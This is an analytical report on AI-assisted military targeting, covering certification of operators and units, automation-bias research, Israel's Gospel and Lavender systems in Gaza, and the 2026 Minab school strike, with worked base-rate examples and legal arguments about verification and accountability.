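The commander first sets the conditions for using the tool in a written order, which the staff can then apply without asking. The order might permit use of the tool's launcher detections in two districts, by day, with images less than six hours old, and require a return to manual search if it snows. The Navy already allows its close-in gun to fire automatically only under similarly strict conditions. Without test results for snow, darkness and old images, the commander would largely be guessing where to set the limits.

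Next, operators would have to qualify by studying the system, practising with it and, if they support lethal decisions, passing an examination suited to their role. Their unit commander would then confirm the qualification. This would give the commander a list of who may review detections, who may recommend a strike and who is still learning. The list's usefulness depends on the examination. If the examination mainly tests whether operators can work through the menus quickly, it will repeat the Army's mistake with Patriot crews, whose certification drills seldom included a wrong classification.

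The most far-reaching proposal is recurring unit certification. Probasco and colleagues want leaders to certify that an organisation can faithfully carry out the commander's intent with the tool, and to reassess this often, "if not continuous[ly]". Units would keep logs and share performance data with testers and data scientists. The commander would receive a dated statement about a specific staff using a specific version of the software.

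CSET does not specify a test, but one could be an exercise in which the commander wants to destroy the launchers while keeping a road open for civilians. The examiners plant 20 false detections, including trucks carrying families along the road, and count how many the staff reject. Even a perfect score would leave considerable doubt, because a staff that normally accepts one false detection in seven would still reject all 20 about 5 percent of the time. Frequent testing would reduce this doubt, provided the staff and software stay much the same.

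CSET also wants each unit to have a responsible-AI officer, comparable to a weapons safety officer. The commander would have one person to ask about the tool's known faults, and operators would know where to report new ones. The job could easily become an extra duty for a junior captain, who may find it hard to tell a colonel to switch off a popular tool.

Finally, this officer would record errors and harm in a central repository open to developers and other units, similar to the one in the Senate committee's draft law. CSET suggests publishing some of the reports. The commander could use the brigade's own record for retraining and any later investigation.

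Those records need enough detail to reconstruct a decision. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) proposes attaching the time, model version, confidence threshold and supporting evidence to every recommendation. She also wants allies to adopt common confidence thresholds, since NATO members currently apply different ones and may act differently on the same data. Under one version of her scheme, a high-confidence identification could authorise immediate action, while a medium-confidence one would go to a person for review. Common thresholds would make allied units more consistent, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that image classifiers can be wrong with high confidence. The brigade's software might misidentify a snow-covered crane with 97 percent confidence because it has never learned what one looks like. A threshold is safe to act on only in conditions where testers have compared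 the confidence scores with what was actually there.

### Horowitz and Kahn's experiment on automation bias

Much of this scheme relies on operators who can tell good advice from bad. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can weaken a user's control over an AI system even when a person formally makes the decision.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how people's background in AI affects their reliance on it. Michael Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who explained the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09. The experiment asked about 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten harder rounds, in which parts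 of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

In most rounds, participants then received a suggestion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested. They decided at random whether the suggestion was correct.

Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time overall. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. For familiarity alone (how much people had heard or read about AI), the rate rose from 19 to 29 percent, then fell to 22. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their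 understanding of it.

The experiment measured reliance, which is not always harmful, since switching to a correct answer is sensible. The researchers could not assign people a background in AI, so something else about the better-informed participants may explain part of the difference. Only 25 participants got full marks on both questions about AI knowledge, so the estimates at the top of the scale are less certain. The participants were also civilians playing a game. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this matters little for such a simple task, but a soldier who has worked with one system for a year and answers to a superior may well behave differently.

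Still, the results suggest that a short introduction to AI could make operators rely on it more without making them better at spotting its errors. Training should therefore continue until operators have seen the tool fail in several ways, and the examination should mix correct and incorrect detections. Examiners would have to count the correct detections an operator rejects as well as the incorrect ones he or she accepts, since an operator who rejected everything would catch every error but also miss every real target.

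A certificate may make people less critical of a tool. In a game, participants were slightly more likely, by about 1.7 percentage points, to follow an AI adviser described as extensively tested, although its suggestions were no better. The effect is small, but it is a reason to tell operators what the tests covered instead of just calling the tool "certified".

### Reliability and "fit"

CSET's proposals work best when someone can find out whether the software was right. An analyst can often check a detected launcher against another image, but advice on how to defeat an enemy brigade is much harder to check.

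*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), an article from the US Army War College, starts from the limits of reliability as a standard. A system is usually considered reliable if it gives accurate and repeatable results in its expected conditions. Pfaff accepts this standard for software that classifies vehicles. It is harder to apply to plans, because a failed plan may have been the best one available, and a successful plan may have rested on a false pattern in the data. He borrows the distinction between "puzzles", which have a right answer, and "mysteries", which do not. The enemy's location is a puzzle that more data can help solve, but what the enemy will do next is a mystery.

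He also argues that greater reliability can make a system more dangerous, both because of the monitoring problem that Hawley saw in Patriot crews and because people gradually lose the skill to replace it. So he would judge the people and software together by how well they "fit" the situation, in three respects:

- **Representation:** does the system present the relevant facts accurately and clearly?
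- **Inference:** do the people and software produce plausible explanations that suit the circumstances?
- **Adaptation:** do they make timely decisions and change their minds when events prove them wrong?

Suppose a language model advises the staff to hold a northern bridge because the enemy brigade will retreat that way. Pfaff is right that a score of "90 percent reliable" would mean little here. The enemy commander may guess the plan and go south. Testing the model on past battles would help only a little, because there are few comparable cases and enemies adapt. Probasco and colleagues note that researchers have adequately validated few combat models that go beyond physics.

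But much of the plan still depends on facts that can be checked, such as the bridge's load limit, how much fuel the trucks need, and whether a hospital stands beside the proposed gun position. Testers can measure how often the model gets such facts wrong, and a commander should not accept "fit" as a substitute for those results.

It is also hard for staff to judge a recommendation's fit by how plausible it sounds, because a language model can write a convincing explanation for a bad recommendation. If the staff already expect a retreat to the north, an explanation that assumes one may seem especially sound. Examiners could test for this by giving the staff several well-written plans, some with a serious error, and counting the errors they find.

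Pfaff would have commanders and staffs assess the tool's fit with the situation during each decision cycle. That could help them notice when the tool is no longer suitable, but it gives a commander little to go on before the first cycle, and the assessors are also the tool's users. He also sets no minimum level of fit. He compares trust in such a system to trust in one's senses, and observes that predators need to catch only enough prey to survive. A brigade's mistakes can be more serious than a missed meal, because attacking the wrong building may kill a family. The law also judges each attack separately, so a good average is no defence.

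Adaptation is the easiest of his three criteria to test. In an exercise, the examiners could send the enemy south at ten o'clock and time how long the staff keep defending the northern bridge. CSET's unit certification could include the result, since it already covers people and software together. The certificate might then state that the staff abandoned a wrong forecast within 40 minutes in eight of ten exercises. The commander could use this record to decide how many troops to commit to the bridge before the enemy's direction was clear, but would still not know whether that night's forecast was right.

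## Israel's target-selection software in Gaza

On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed the Gaza Strip, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. Israel responded by bombing Gaza far more heavily than in its earlier wars there, and its military used software to help find targets. Two well-known systems are Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), which suggests buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which reportedly scores people by how likely they are to be militants.

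American commanders have published little about the limits they set when they use Maven. Israeli intelligence officers have given journalists specific figures for their own limits, including how many civilians a strike was allowed to kill. But they spoke anonymously, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny much of what they said.

### The anonymous accounts and the public record

+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023 with the Hebrew site Local Call, bases its account of Gospel on seven unnamed current and former members of Israeli intelligence. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies on six unnamed intelligence officers who served in the war. The Guardian also reported on Lavender, but Fortune (2024) notes that the magazine had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper, so the two reports do not independently confirm each other. *The Israel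 Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from RUSI, a London defence think tank, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the IDF's systems.

Some of the evidence is on the record. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told an Israeli news site in 2023 that the army used to create 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its AI-assisted "machine" had produced 100 a day in the war of May 2021. In a 2023 lecture, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that this system is either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology.

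The IDF (2024) published its own account of the software in June 2024 and last updated it in October 2026. It describes Gospel as a tool that suggests objects for an analyst to investigate, and Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that cross-references existing intelligence. The IDF says neither may be the sole basis for identifying a target. An analyst must identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. The IDF rejects as "completely false" the claims that the systems select targets autonomously or that it uses them to strike targets in violation of international law.

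If the lecture was about Lavender, it is hard to reconcile with the description of Lavender as a mere database, though the lecturer also said that people make the decisions. Much of the remaining conflict between the accounts may arise because the IDF describes its written procedures, while the officers describe what they did under pressure in the first weeks of a war. Both accounts could be largely accurate, in which case the procedures did not control how officers used the software.

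### How Gospel and Lavender find targets

Gospel draws on sources such as drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data. According to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, the army had been short of targets, so it had set up a targeting directorate to build a bank of them before a war began. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025), a study for the University of Copenhagen's Centre for Military Studies, puts Gospel's output at 200 targets in ten days, work that would take 25 to 30 analysts about 200 days. That is 20 targets a day, a fifth of the rate Kochavi gave, and neither figure measures how many of the targets were correct.

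The IDF said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in 2021. It did not say how many of these targets Gospel had suggested. According to one former intelligence officer, a person looked at every target but did not need to spend long on it.

Unnamed sources also told +972 Magazine that the army bombed a category of "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings, mainly to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. The air force's chief of staff said every attack had a legitimate military target. If the sources are right about the purpose, better software would not have made these attacks lawful, because the fault would lie in the commander's intent.

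According to the officers, Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Its developers gave it data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and it searched the rest of the population for people with similar characteristics. A book by Unit 8200's commander suggests these might include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or often changing phones or addresses.

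Human Rights Watch identifies the method in the lecture as "positive unlabelled learning". The developers have examples of confirmed militants, but everyone else is unlabelled, including both civilians and unidentified militants. When the software picks out an unlabelled person, nobody can tell from the data whether it has found a militant or made a mistake, so somebody has to investigate.

War also changes the data. One officer said that people in Gaza changed phones constantly during the fighting, gave them to relatives or lost them. By late November 2023, 1.7 million people had left their homes. If Lavender used the characteristics listed in the book, ordinary families fleeing the bombing would have looked more like militants.

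### Thresholds as a commander's intent in numbers

A commander might tell a targeting staff to destroy Hamas's armed wing while limiting harm to civilians. That order doesn't specify how sure the staff must be that someone is a fighter, or how many bystanders they may kill in an attack on him. According to the officers, the army set numbers for both. Everything in this table comes from unnamed sources, except the lecturer's remark that his unit determined the threshold.

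| Setting | Reported value | Who set it | Changes in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above which Lavender marked a person | Unknown, but it marked up to 37,000 people | Intelligence staff, whose ranks are unknown | Officers lowered it on days with too few targets |
| Civilian deaths allowed for a junior fighter | 15 or 20 | The army, with approval from its international law department | Reportedly fell to five after the first week, then rose again |
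| Civilian deaths allowed for a senior commander | More than 100 on several occasions, and about 300 in one case | The army, for particular attacks | Much higher than in earlier wars |
| Time spent checking a junior fighter's name | About 20 seconds | One officer's own practice, under a protocol that required only a check that the target was male | Officers had checked more thoroughly at first |

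The IDF denies having had such a kill list and says it assesses the military advantage and civilian harm of each strike individually. The anonymous accounts also differ. An officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior fighters lasted only a week or two, but other sources said the army gave general approval to use Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. One account may have the dates wrong, or the sources may have served in different units.

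If the numbers are broadly right, the choice of threshold had far more influence than any single approval, because lowering it by a few points may add thousands of names, while rejecting one name affects one house. A senior officer identified as B. said that he and his colleagues used a lower threshold on days when they had run out of targets, because superiors were shouting at them to find more. Under that arrangement, the required certainty depended partly on how many bombs the air force was ready to drop.

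Junior staff could also make large changes to who was tracked. One source said that he had added about 1,200 people to a tracking system "totally of my own accord" because the number of attacks had fallen. The system, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home. Trabucco and Larsen describe a stricter rule, under which the chief of staff or his deputy must approve every individual target. Reviewing 37,000 names at one minute each would take one person almost 26 days of continuous work. The rule may have applied only to the few senior commanders on the army's earlier lists, or most of the marked people may never have reached the approval stage.

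Lavender's definition of a militant mattered as much as its score threshold. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers said the developers had included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers in the training data as "Hamas operatives". The software would then give high scores to people who communicated like civil defence workers. A commander who had set a strict threshold might not know that the scores reflected this broader definition.

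The reported civilian limits were far looser than those in some recent American operations. +972 Magazine quotes General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the war against Islamic State, as saying that the limit for a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero, and that he needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. Under the American method for estimating collateral damage, somebody more senior had to decide on any strike expected to exceed the limit, whereas the Israeli officers said that staying within the limit was enough to permit a strike.

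### The sample that found 90 percent accuracy

The officers said that Lavender had been only an auxiliary tool until intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked. They found that it had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90 percent of cases. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name, in effect accrediting the system on the basis of one test.

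A random sample can be good evidence of how accurate a list is. Suppose the staff checked 300 randomly chosen names and judged 270 correct. The usual margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points, so the accuracy of the whole list was probably between 87 and 93 percent. If Lavender marked 37,000 people with that accuracy, between about 2,400 and 5,000 of them would have had no link to Hamas. Checking a larger sample would narrow this range without removing the errors from the list.

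The result also depends on what the staff counted as correct. Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed force, so a police clerk might have been affiliated with Hamas without being a lawful target. If the staff counted such people as correct, fewer than 90 percent of the people on the list were fighters. The staff may also have checked each name against the same surveillance data that Lavender had used. A phone registered to the wrong brother would then have misled both the software and the person checking it.

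Finally, the sample tested only whether the names were correct, not whether the right man was in the house that the air force bombed. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger. A name that was correct in the sample could therefore lead to the wrong man a week later. The check that the target was male would catch very few of these cases. +972 Magazine also reports that officers sometimes bombed a house when the target was not there, because nobody had verified his presence in real time.

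### A worked example of base rates

Civilians greatly outnumber fighters, so false alarms can make up much of a list of people flagged as fighters, as they did in the Maven example with rocket launchers. In this example, also with invented numbers, a territory has 1.1 million adults, of whom 35,000 are fighters. The software flags 95 percent of the fighters and correctly clears 98 percent of everyone else.

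If target-selection software marks 95 percent of 35,000 fighters and 2 percent of the other 1,065,000 adults, its list contains 33,250 fighters and 21,300 other people. About 39 percent of the 54,550 people on the list are therefore not fighters.

The proportion changes quickly with the threshold:

| Threshold | Fighters caught | Others cleared | Fighters marked | Others marked | Share of list who are fighters |
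|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 99.8% | 28,000 | 2,130 | 93% |
| Middle | 95% | 98% | 33,250 | 21,300 | 61% |
| Low | 98% | 95% | 34,300 | 53,250 | 39% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds 1,050 fighters and 31,950 other people to the list. Most of the easily recognised fighters are already on it, so the new names come mostly from the much larger civilian population.

The 90 percent reported for Lavender can be compared with the last column because it is the share of marked people whom the staff judged to be correctly marked, so it already accounts for how rare militants are. But it applies only to the threshold in use when they drew the sample. If the army in the example tested its software at the high threshold, it would find 93 percent accuracy. If it then lowered the threshold to get more targets, most of the people on the list would be civilians, but the commander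 would still have a test report showing 93 percent. An approval would have to state the threshold and lapse if anyone changed it.

Checking whether each person is male would help somewhat in the example. If half of the 21,300 people marked in error at the middle threshold were women and the check caught all of them, fighters would make up 76 percent of the remaining list. The check would take about 300 hours at 20 seconds a name. A one-hour investigation of every name would take 54,550 hours, or 55 days for 100 analysts working ten hours a day. An army that wants tens of thousands of targets within weeks has to hire many more analysts, accept weaker checks or settle for a shorter list.

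### The legal argument over verification

Israel has not ratified Additional Protocol I, but the IDF says its procedures require feasible precautions and a proportionality assessment before each strike. The procedures define lawful human targets as members of an organised armed group or people taking a direct part in hostilities. By this definition, a junior member of Hamas's armed wing is a lawful target even at home, and A., one of the officers most critical of the policy, agreed that killing a Hamas soldier was "clearly permitted".

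There is a reasonable case for using software to find such people. Trabucco and Larsen note that commanders have long relied on technology and analysts' reports, and that the reasonable-commander standard allows for honest mistakes. The IDF told the Washington Post, in a report carried by the NZ Herald, that its tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate. B. trusted a statistical method more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Human analysts also make mistakes, but the IDF has not published their error rate, so the software can't be fairly compared with them.

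Human Rights Watch objects that Lavender reverses the legal presumption that a person is a civilian, because it assigns suspicion to a whole population. Scoring alone probably does not reverse the presumption, since an army is allowed to search a population for its enemies. The presumption is at risk if a high score is enough to permit an attack and nobody looks for evidence that the person is a civilian. The IDF says its rules forbid such attacks, but the anonymous officers say they were routine for junior targets.

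Whether more checking was feasible depends partly on urgency. One officer who defended the practice said that in war there is no time to investigate every target, and that only senior commanders were worth the effort. That argument would be strong for a crew facing an incoming missile, but it is weaker when the target is a man asleep at home, whom the army could have watched for another day. The IDF could reply that fighters might disappear into tunnels in the meantime, but that risk would have to be plausible for the particular person.

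Trabucco and Larsen compare Lavender with a British campaign group's three conditions for meaningful human control: adequate information, a positive human action and accountability. They think an analyst may still understand the situation around a target, but is less able to judge a recommendation without knowing how the software reached it. Someone must still authorise the attack, but a 20-second check is unlikely to serve the purpose of that requirement. They argue that a commander cannot escape liability by blaming the software, and that a commander who reasonably doubts a system's reliability must stop using it.

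A tool with a known error rate of 10 percent might be excellent for choosing which 500 people analysts should investigate first. Using it as the only evidence for killing someone would be much harder to justify, particularly if officers knew that shared phones often caused errors and had no procedure for catching those errors. Senior Israeli officers debated whether the software's recommendations received enough scrutiny, according to the Jerusalem Post's summary of the Washington Post's investigation.

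In a December 2006 case about targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court required well-founded and carefully verified information about the identity and activities of a civilian suspected of taking part in hostilities. It also required an independent investigation after the attack. Government lawyers could argue that the ruling does not fully apply to members of an organised armed group, because they are not civilians. But the army first has to establish that a person is a member, and Lavender could be wrong about membership.

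### Proportionality and fixed civilian limits

The officers said the army applied its limit of 15 or 20 civilians to all junior fighters, without weighing the expected harm against the military advantage in each case. The IDF says it assesses every strike individually and "not categorically". A fixed limit could be compatible with this if the army still assessed each strike that fell below it. If the limit replaced that assessment, the army could have accepted as many civilian deaths in a strike on a cook as in one on a rocket engineer.

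The IDF could argue that junior fighters matter collectively, because an army cannot fight without them. Several states judge the advantage of an attack as a whole rather than by its separate parts, but it would be a considerable stretch to treat months of raids on private homes as one attack. The IDF also blames Hamas for placing fighters and weapons among civilians. The anonymous officers confirmed that Hamas did this, but said that no military activity took place in most of the homes the IDF bombed. Even when a home is used for military activity, the attacker must still weigh the harm to civilians.

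Three sources said that the army used only unguided bombs against junior fighters marked by Lavender, because guided ones were scarce and expensive. An army may save its best weapons for more important targets, but if a junior fighter's death is not worth a guided bomb, it is harder for the military to argue that it is worth the lives of 15 civilians.

The software's error rate should also affect the calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army bombs 1,000 houses, each containing one marked man and ten civilians, and kills everyone inside. If the software identified 90 percent of the men correctly, 900 of the strikes kill 900 fighters and 9,000 civilians. The other 100 strikes kill 1,100 civilians, including the wrongly marked men, for no military advantage. An officer who considers only the limit of 15 would approve all 1,000 strikes.

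Estimates of how many people were in a house could also be wrong. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data that the IDF had put online, apparently by mistake. It included population figures for 620 blocks of Gaza, which matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the IDF used the figures. The military also tracked more than a million mobile phones to see which areas people had left. After Israel cut off the electricity, a family still at home with dead phone batteries could have been missing from the tracking data.

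### Who could answer for the settings

The officer who spent 20 seconds on a name is the easiest person to connect with a particular death, but had little influence over the policy. If the reports are accurate, whoever approved Lavender's lists knew that about one name in ten would be wrong and that strikes would often kill families. A prosecutor could argue that this meets the Rome Statute's requirement of knowledge, since someone who approves thousands of such strikes knows that some will be aimed at civilians, even without knowing which. The defence would reply that every large bombing campaign has a foreseeable rate of error, and that foreseeing mistakes is different from intending to attack civilians. This defence is weaker if commanders could easily have reduced the errors and chose not to.

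In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, and Yoav Gallant, the former defence minister. The court claims jurisdiction in Gaza because Palestine is a member, but Israel rejects its jurisdiction. The allegations mainly concern starvation as a method of warfare and crimes against humanity. The judges also found reasonable grounds to hold both men responsible, as civilian superiors, for intentional attacks on civilians, but said the prosecution's material supported findings on only two incidents. They did not mention Gospel or Lavender in their public announcement.

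To connect a death with Lavender's settings, an investigator would need the target's score, the threshold that day, the name of the officer who checked the target, and the estimate of how many civilians were in the house. They would also need to know who last changed the threshold and on whose authority. The IDF would hold any such records.

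## The 2026 Iran war and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Maven to plan the American part of the campaign, Operation Epic Fury. On the first day American missiles destroyed an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 100 children. The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published the results, so the fullest accounts come from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

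### The scale and speed of targeting

According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, Central Command used Anthropic's Claude inside Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The article puts the pace at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It also cites a Pentagon total of 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Claims Trump 'Kicked Their Teeth In' With 'Historic Military Victory'* (2026) quotes Hegseth giving a similar figure on 10 November, but for targets. The two counts are not equivalent, since a single target, such as a large base, may need several missiles. The highest figure, 5,000 targets in a single day, is Project Maven's own claim.

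The first-day figure fits what Central Command had built the system to do. General Michael Kurilla, the command's previous head, said the system could handle more than a thousand targets every 24 hours and that his successor, Admiral Brad Cooper, was using it against Iran. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, the CNN reporter Lyngaas quotes Kurilla and cites several unnamed sources who said Claude flagged potential targets for commanders.

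Planners chose the first day's targets in advance. Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven* reports that staff reviewed and approved more than 1,000 possible targets within days, when they would once have had weeks or months. A second War on the Rocks article divides one day by 1,000 strikes to get about 86 seconds per decision, which assumes that one officer approved the strikes one after another as they happened. If 20 teams had worked around the clock for three days, a team would have had about 86 minutes per target, long enough to look at a recent satellite picture. The real number of teams is not public.

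### The strike on the school

Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), less than 100 yards away according to Military Times. The building was once inside the base's perimeter, but Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separating the two went up sometime between 2013 and 2016. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a website.

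Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds on a Saturday, a school day in Iran, and other missiles hit the base next door. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact", according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*. That finding counts against the possibility that a missile aimed at the base went astray. Cooper told Congress in May that the school was on an active IRGC cruise missile base. The wall and the separate entrances make that description misleading, although the base itself was a lawful target.

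The published death tolls differ:

- **156.** Minab's prosecutor gave this total in April. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, lists the dead as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a clinic technician.
- **More than 150, including at least 123 children.** Bloomberg published this count in September.
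- **168.** UN and Iranian officials have used this figure. In November Iranian media repeated it, with 123 children among the dead, according to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), from a Russian state outlet.
- **At least 175.** Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, gave this number in March.

Some reports add to the confusion by giving 168 as the number of children. The United States has not confirmed any toll. In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, the Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand objected that every figure came from the Iranian government. Iran Prism, an anonymous website, says in *Iran Today* that the rights group Hengaw had confirmed 58 victims by name after three weeks. That count is a minimum, because a group working from abroad during a war will miss people. The prosecutor's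 total is the most detailed and is close to Bloomberg's.

### What was wrong with the target data

The best account of the cause is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies mainly on officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, who said the military's primary intelligence database still listed the site as an IRGC facility. An analyst had noticed changes to the site by 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to that database.

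NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites the New York Times as saying that targeting staff used a seven-year-old satellite picture, which did not show the school. But the wall and the playground were already there in 2019, seven years before the strike, so either the picture was older than reported or it showed the school and nobody recognised it.

Either way, the picture was far older than the 90 days normally allowed by the most recent public rules for collateral damage estimates. An estimate would not have counted the pupils, because planners thought the building was purely military. But an analyst who opened a new picture to prepare the estimate might have noticed the playground.

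### How far AI contributed

Staff entered the site into Maven under its old label, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. The officials said some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. They could not explain where that expectation came from.

Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. No public evidence shows that an image-recognition model mistook the school for a barracks, or that Claude picked it out. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* summarises an early internal finding, reported by the New York Times, that human error was to blame and not the technology. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school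 strike* notes that the reporting does not show that an AI system decided to attack a school.

These accounts are compatible. The label was wrong years before anyone put it into Maven, and the officials say people then checked it less because they trusted the software. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI carried the faulty intelligence into decisions at unprecedented speed and left fewer opportunities to verify it. Maven reduced much of the work of preparing lists of proposed targets to minutes, from hours in earlier conflicts. Old data can also cause such a mistake without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade partly because military databases still had its former address. To show that Maven made the Minab error more likely, investigators would need to know how often staff caught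 stale entries when they prepared the lists more slowly.

The misunderstanding about who checked the data is easier to establish. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government keeps primary responsibility for data quality, but that users often misunderstand what the contract provides. A written concept of operations could have settled this in one line, for example by requiring an analyst to confirm every building against an image less than 90 days old. An exercise could have tested the staff by including a school with an old military label in the target list.

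After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. Users now have more reason to expect warnings, so they need to know how many outdated entries the functions miss.

### The investigation

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that American missiles had hit the school. In early March Reuters reported that military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible (Stewart and Ali, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). On 13 March Hegseth announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command. "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it," he said.

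By 19 June this investigation was in its final stages, according to KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). But in July CNN reported that the Pentagon had for months failed to start the last phase of a review of the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* indicates that the delay concerned a separate intelligence review. In the investigation that began in March, investigators had already interviewed service members involved in the strike.

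In mid-October Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the elections of 3 November at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, another Bloomberg story, says the investigation had been nearly complete for months, though the Pentagon still called it ongoing. The report does not appear to have come out by early December. The House committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of completion, but that deadline would have little force if the Pentagon never declared the investigation complete. The Senate's draft also seeks to compel the report's release.

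The Army has moved faster in investigating an Iranian drone strike that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait a day after the Minab strike. It briefed at least three of the families in mid-November, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, but the Army's report is not public either.

Nobody is publicly known to have lost a post, received a reprimand or faced charges over the school strike. President Trump, who had at first blamed Iran, said in July, "I don't think anybody's going to ever be able to say what happened there." In September Republican Representative Thomas Massie introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth that linked the strike to Hegseth's cuts in civilian protection. In November Iran said it had begun proceedings in the United States and four European countries and was considering going to the International Criminal Court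 (ICC). States usually have immunity in foreign courts for military acts. Iran is not a member of the ICC, so it would first have to accept the court's jurisdiction.

### What the law would ask of the people involved

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. It said American forces had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) had argued in March that the attack almost certainly broke the rule on precautions.

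The evidence for a breach by the state is strong. The staff were planning a surprise attack and were not under fire. A day's delay would not have lost the target, since it was a building, and the playground was visible in recent images. The political demand for a huge first wave explains the hurry, but the government chose to attack that way, so the hurry is a weak reason for calling a check of those images unfeasible.

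A conviction would be harder to obtain, because a commander who honestly believed the label did not intend to attack civilians. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, criticises the mission for not doing more to make its case for war crimes convincing. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of intent or recklessness, and that this failure was so obvious that the staff could hardly deny accepting the risk. This argument is persuasive only for people who knew how old the data were, because an officer who saw an entry that looked current did not accept that risk.

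Joseph Orenstein, writing for Just Security, favors Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which covers dereliction of duty. As quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026), he says a prosecutor would have to prove a legal duty and its culpable neglect, but not intent to hit a school. The prosecutor would still have to show whose duty it was to check the age of the data, and the confusion over Maven's role would let each defendant blame someone else.

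### Human decisions and the approval button

The Pentagon says that people make every lethal decision. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee. "AI is not making lethal decisions." A Pentagon official told CNN that an AI tool's operator and the chain of command are responsible for its lawful use.

The known facts about Minab are consistent with this. Berliner Zeitung lists intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, target planners, lawyers, commanders and launch crews among the people involved. They did not prevent the strike on the school, because each could rely on a label that someone else had supposedly checked.

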